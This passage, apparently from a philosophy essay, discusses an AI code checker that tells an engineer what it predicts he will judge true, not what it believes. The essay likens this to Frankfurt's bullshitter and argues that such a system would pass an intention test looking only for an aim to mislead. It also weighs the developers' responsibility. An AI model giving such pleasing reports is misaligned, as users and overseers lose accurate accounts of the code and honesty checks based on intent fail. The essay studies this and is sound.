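The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internals as well as its answers. But the system it describes is much like Frankfurt's bullshitter. It predicts what the engineer would judge to be true and tells him that, without aiming to mislead him. Its own beliefs about the code affect the answer only where they help predict his verdict. The system would therefore pass an intention test that looks only for an aim to mislead.

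The developers, however, do have intentions. If they sell their system as a reliable code checker without knowing that it has learned to please the engineer, they aren't misleading anyone on purpose. If they find out and keep selling it as reliable because customers like the answers, they are in the same position as the press officer who kept the alarming drafts.
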